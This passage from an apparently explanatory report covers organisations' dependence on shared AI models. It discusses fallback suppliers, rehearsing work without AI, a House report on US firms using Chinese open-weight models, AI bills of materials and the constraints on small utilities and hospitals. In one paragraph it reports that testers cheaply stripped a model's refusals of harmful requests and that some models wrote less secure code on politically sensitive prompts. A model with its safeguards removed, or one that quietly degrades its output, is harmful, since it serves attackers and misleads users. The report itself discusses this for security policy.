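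A second AI supplier is most useful as a fallback after a failure. The company has to test its important tools on that supplier's model in advance, or it will be testing them during an emergency.

Companies should also rehearse working without AI, for instance by switching off the shared model for one shift. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Staff restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A company whose experienced operators have retired might find during a rehearsal that its remaining staff don't know how to do this.

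Some tools will still be unsafe after all this, perhaps because they are useless without a dangerous permission or because the supplier has closed. The company should replace these last, since replacement is slow and expensive. The replacement might be ordinary software or a person instead of another AI model.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Replacement became a political issue on 20 November, when the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report compares these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

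The investigators got documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. If each exchange took an employee five minutes, Airbnb would need more than 800 extra people working full shifts every day to replace the assistant, so this use is well past the pilot stage.

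DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. A customer could have listed Cursor among its AI systems without knowing that it contained a Chinese model.

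Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairs' warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Their strongest evidence comes from the telecoms equipment. For AI itself, they say that replacing models can take "months of work". DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

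The warning therefore looks exaggerated for a company that knows which models it uses, but more plausible for the country as a whole, because developers can rename a model and build it into other products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Finding the models would cause much of the delay, and companies can start looking for them before anyone decides whether to remove them.

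Airbnb and DoorDash had good reasons to use Chinese AI models. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairs acknowledged that these models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees looked at, behind six Chinese ones. The two companies had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

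A company that has downloaded a model also can't lose access to it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5 in June. But it may be unable to get newer versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

Some of the security evidence is relevant to these companies. For example, researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which matters to anyone using them to write software. Other evidence is about attackers using the models. According to the report, testers spent about $4,400 to lower one Chinese model's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The report also describes recent break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly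 used a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about attackers, but attackers will have the models whether or not Airbnb stops using them.

The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The government has already started with its own systems. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) welcomed an October order removing DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies. A ban makes more sense for software that controls a power station than for software that answers questions about holiday rentals. Companies could also follow a ban more easily if they had a good alternative, and the chairs propose a national effort to develop American open-weight models.

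Their most useful proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Operators need this information about American models too, since any widely shared model can have a serious flaw. But Thapa and colleagues point out that knowing a model's origin doesn't show how it will behave, and that the tools for making such lists are still immature.

### What operators can't do alone

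An operator can take some of these steps tomorrow, but for others it needs information or money from someone else.

| Step | What the operator can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| List the tools | Check contracts and ask staff | Suppliers have to name the models in their products |
| Map what they share | Map its own models and data | A regulator has to combine the maps of many companies |
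| Rank them by harm | Estimate its own losses | Other companies have to say how their services depend on it |
| Cut permissions | Limit access and cap payments | Suppliers have to offer settings that are detailed enough |
| Monitor and approve | Decide who may stop a tool | Suppliers have to provide logs, and other victims have to share warnings |
| Rehearse without AI | Switch tools off for a shift | Suppliers and neighbouring services have to join larger exercises |
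| Replace unsafe tools | Change supplier or return to manual work | Governments may have to help pay if they order the removal |

European financial regulators already combine firms' records to see which technology suppliers the sector depends on. EU rules require financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, and in November 2025 regulators used these to identify 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No bank could have identified these suppliers from its own contracts alone. A similar register for AI would need to include the model each product is built on, or regulators could mistake ten products that share one model for ten independent systems.

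Small organisations have trouble even with the steps they could take alone. Most of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people. If a security specialist costs $200,000 a year, a utility with 2,000 customers would have to charge each of them another $100 a year, while one with 500,000 customers would need only 40 cents. Twenty utilities with 2,000 customers each could share the specialist for $5 per customer. Small buyers also have little power to make a supplier reveal its models, and a hospital that gets its AI through its records system can't easily add a second supplier.

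Smaller organisations have some advantages. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran disabled a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to operating the equipment by hand. A small utility can keep that ability cheaply as long as it doesn't let AI replace the last people who know how the pumps work.

Many small hospitals also have less to retrofit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that this technology gap can become a gap in care, so waiting can harm patients. But a hospital that hasn't signed a contract can still ask for a list of models, narrow permissions and a way to leave. A supplier would have more reason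 to agree if several hospitals negotiated together.
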